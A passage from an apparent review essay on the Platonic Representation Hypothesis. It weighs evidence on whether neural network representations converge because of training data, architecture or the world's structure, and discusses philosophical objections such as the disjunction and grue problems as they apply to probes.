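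Later work suggests that fracture isn't inevitable. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second objective to gradient descent that rewards representations a small autoencoder can compress. With this objective, networks trained to reproduce Picbreeder images had better-organised representations, and a transformer needed far fewer training steps to generalise on modular division. But if organisation depends on an extra objective, the task alone doesn't determine it. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), unified solutions are rare among all the representations that solve a given problem, which would explain this. Huh and colleagues' appeal to simplicity works only if training finds the rare simple solution unaided.

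The skulls do not refute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns large models and rests mostly on comparisons between models trained by gradient descent. Two fractured networks might still resemble each other. The result also fits identifiability theory, since equal predictions constrain a network's last layer but not its earlier ones.

Fracture does matter for the weak form. Suppose someone fits a probe for "inside an eye socket" using only the left half of the skull. In the bred network, mirrored pixels produce similar values, so the probe should also work on the right half. In the trained network it may not, and each half may need its own probe. Doshi and colleagues found the same problem in a network that represented a concept along different directions in two languages. A concept can therefore be recoverable in every context even if no single probe recovers it in all of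 them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. Probes on ordinary inputs would miss this difference.

### The world, the data or the people behind the data

The similarities between models could come from the structure of the world, overlapping training data, similar designs, human labels or the training procedure. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) traces the agreement between deep linear networks to a side effect of stochastic gradient descent, which acts as if it also penalised large gradients.

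Similar design is a weak explanation on its own, because untrained networks hardly agree on displacements. Training data seem to matter more than design where researchers can compare the two. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged their models in a tree by similarity, the models grouped first by training dataset and only later by architecture. One model, MACE, was trained on small molecules and lay far from a model of nearly identical design trained on materials. The ResNet18 result shows that design can still matter when the task and the data are the same.

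Human labels don't seem necessary either. DINO learned from images without labels or captions, yet its displacement score with Llama 3 8B was 0.306, almost the same as CLIP's 0.311. Many of the models of matter learned to predict energies and forces from physical simulations, which involve no human labels, and they also grew more alike as they improved.

Overlapping data is the most serious rival to the world itself. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on much the same web pages, code, books and encyclopedia articles, and that vision models such as CLIP and SigLIP share many of their captioned images. They offer three reasons why this can't be the whole explanation:

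- Vision and language models agree although one kind learns from pictures and the other from text.
- Models with quite different training sets agree, such as a large CLIP trained on web images and a smaller MAE trained on ImageNet, with a displacement score of 0.38.
- Untrained networks do not agree.

The last reason rules out architecture as the explanation but does not rule out shared data. The comparison between vision and language is better evidence, but the images and text do not come from independent sources, even when they are stored in separate files. People photograph what interests them and write about the same things, often on the same page. The comparison between CLIP and MAE has the same weakness, since people took both sets of photographs. Shang and colleagues themselves regard how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question.

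The results on unfamiliar molecules favour the data explanation. If models had recovered the physics behind their training sets, their useful agreement should have extended to other matter that obeys the same physics. But it broke down outside the training data, and Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models do not yet encode truly universal structure.

The world and the data can both explain what models share, because the world is one cause of the data. Ramidi and Scharp place human experience between the two. Mountains and trails occur together in the world, so people experience them together, and words and pictures of them occur together in the data. On this account, models share the patterns of the world as people experience them. Those patterns might hold for everything made on Earth by creatures like us and still be foreign to a species with different senses.

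The accounts make different predictions about data that people did not select. If the world's structure drives convergence, models trained on recordings from unfamiliar instruments or other species should still align with ours. Ramidi and Scharp propose a more practical test, in which researchers would build a virtual world with known factors, generate pictures, sounds and text from it, and vary how much of the world each kind of data covers. The world-model study comes closest to this test, but all its predictors learned from the same simulated scenes, so the effect of a shared world cannot be separated from the effect of shared data.

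The evidence so far favours training data over architecture as the explanation for convergence, and it shows that convergence can occur without human labels. Nobody has isolated what the world contributes beyond the data. This limits the weak form of the hypothesis as much as the strong one. The capable models studied so far all learned from material people collected, so claims about other models are extrapolation.

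### What a shared structure is about

Even if models' representations matched perfectly, that would not establish what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026) raise this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a system enters a certain state whenever it sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and occasionally be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Both descriptions fit the record of what causes the state. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

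Similarity scores can't solve the disjunction problem, since two models could have identical kernels and make the same mistakes about horses. Landau and Keren also see the problem in Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models can look more alike by chance, but that link seems weaker than they suggest. Calibration removes chance similarity, but even a perfect score after calibration wouldn't determine what a state is about.

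Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. They hold that a state represents dogs if its function in the system is to guide behaviour towards dogs, so its activation by a horse is an error. Classical versions derive that function from evolution, which would exclude AI models. Nicholas Shea's version also allows learning and feedback to establish it. According to Landau and Keren, a defender of the Platonic hypothesis should therefore show which internal states help a model succeed at a task and how later parts of the model use them. Steering vectors that still work after being transferred between models provide some of this evidence, because they show that the target model's later layers respond to the transferred direction. They don't yet show that the direction's function is to produce that response.

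The disjunction problem also affects the weak form, because probes rely on correlations too. A probe for "dog" that succeeds on every test photograph may be detecting "dog, or horse in poor light". Controls can rule out particular alternatives, such as position in a text or the identity of a word, but not every possible one. The weak form avoids this problem if it claims only that a probe can predict a property of the inputs, but claiming that every model has the concept of a dog would require a theory of content.

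A second objection is that converging kernels do not imply Platonic ideals. According to *Reality and Practice*, the models in Huh and colleagues' derivation converge on a statistic describing which observations occur together, and nothing in the mathematics requires an ideal object behind it. The paper argues instead for a reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions whose members resemble one another like relatives, with no single feature common to all. On this reading, pictures and words match because people use them together in a physical world that limits what works, so the geometry should change as those practices change.

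A defender can accept most of this, because Huh and colleagues define reality as a joint distribution over events, which is itself relational. But the two readings have different implications for models trained on text from different periods. If the geometry follows human practice, it should drift between those models even if the physical world has stayed the same. The weak form is largely unaffected, because it makes no claim about what explains the shared concepts.

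Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five theses about shared structure in models. They defend the thesis that models share a structure, which they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, but reject the thesis that this structure represents the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether models share more of it over time, whether it is accurate, or whether it is becoming more accurate. The weak form is close to the Representational Alignment Hypothesis but requires less, since concepts can be recoverable from two models that have no geometry in common.

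Their simplest argument is that representations can share structure even when nothing real corresponds to it, as with dragons. "Dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart lies near the corresponding Portuguese words, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents. They make a similar point about heat. Someone who warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in room-temperature water, feels the water as cold with the warmed hand and hot with the cooled one. Models could agree perfectly about words such as "hot" because people's experiences are alike, without capturing anything fundamental about water.

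A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that stories and paintings are also events in the world, so a model that places dragons near serpents is right about what people write and draw. Landau and Keren allow such a modest reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations. This reply works, but if "reality" includes everything people say and paint, the hypothesis is no longer an alternative to the explanation from human experience.

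Ramidi and Scharp also borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so these emeralds can't show which category is better. Ramidi and Scharp use the puzzle to argue that familiar categories need not be fundamental. The puzzle also applies to probes, because a probe for "green" that has passed every test so far has also passed every test for "grue", and this would be true in every model. Agreement among models therefore helps identify the concept a probe has found only to the extent that the tests include inputs that fit one rival concept but not the other.
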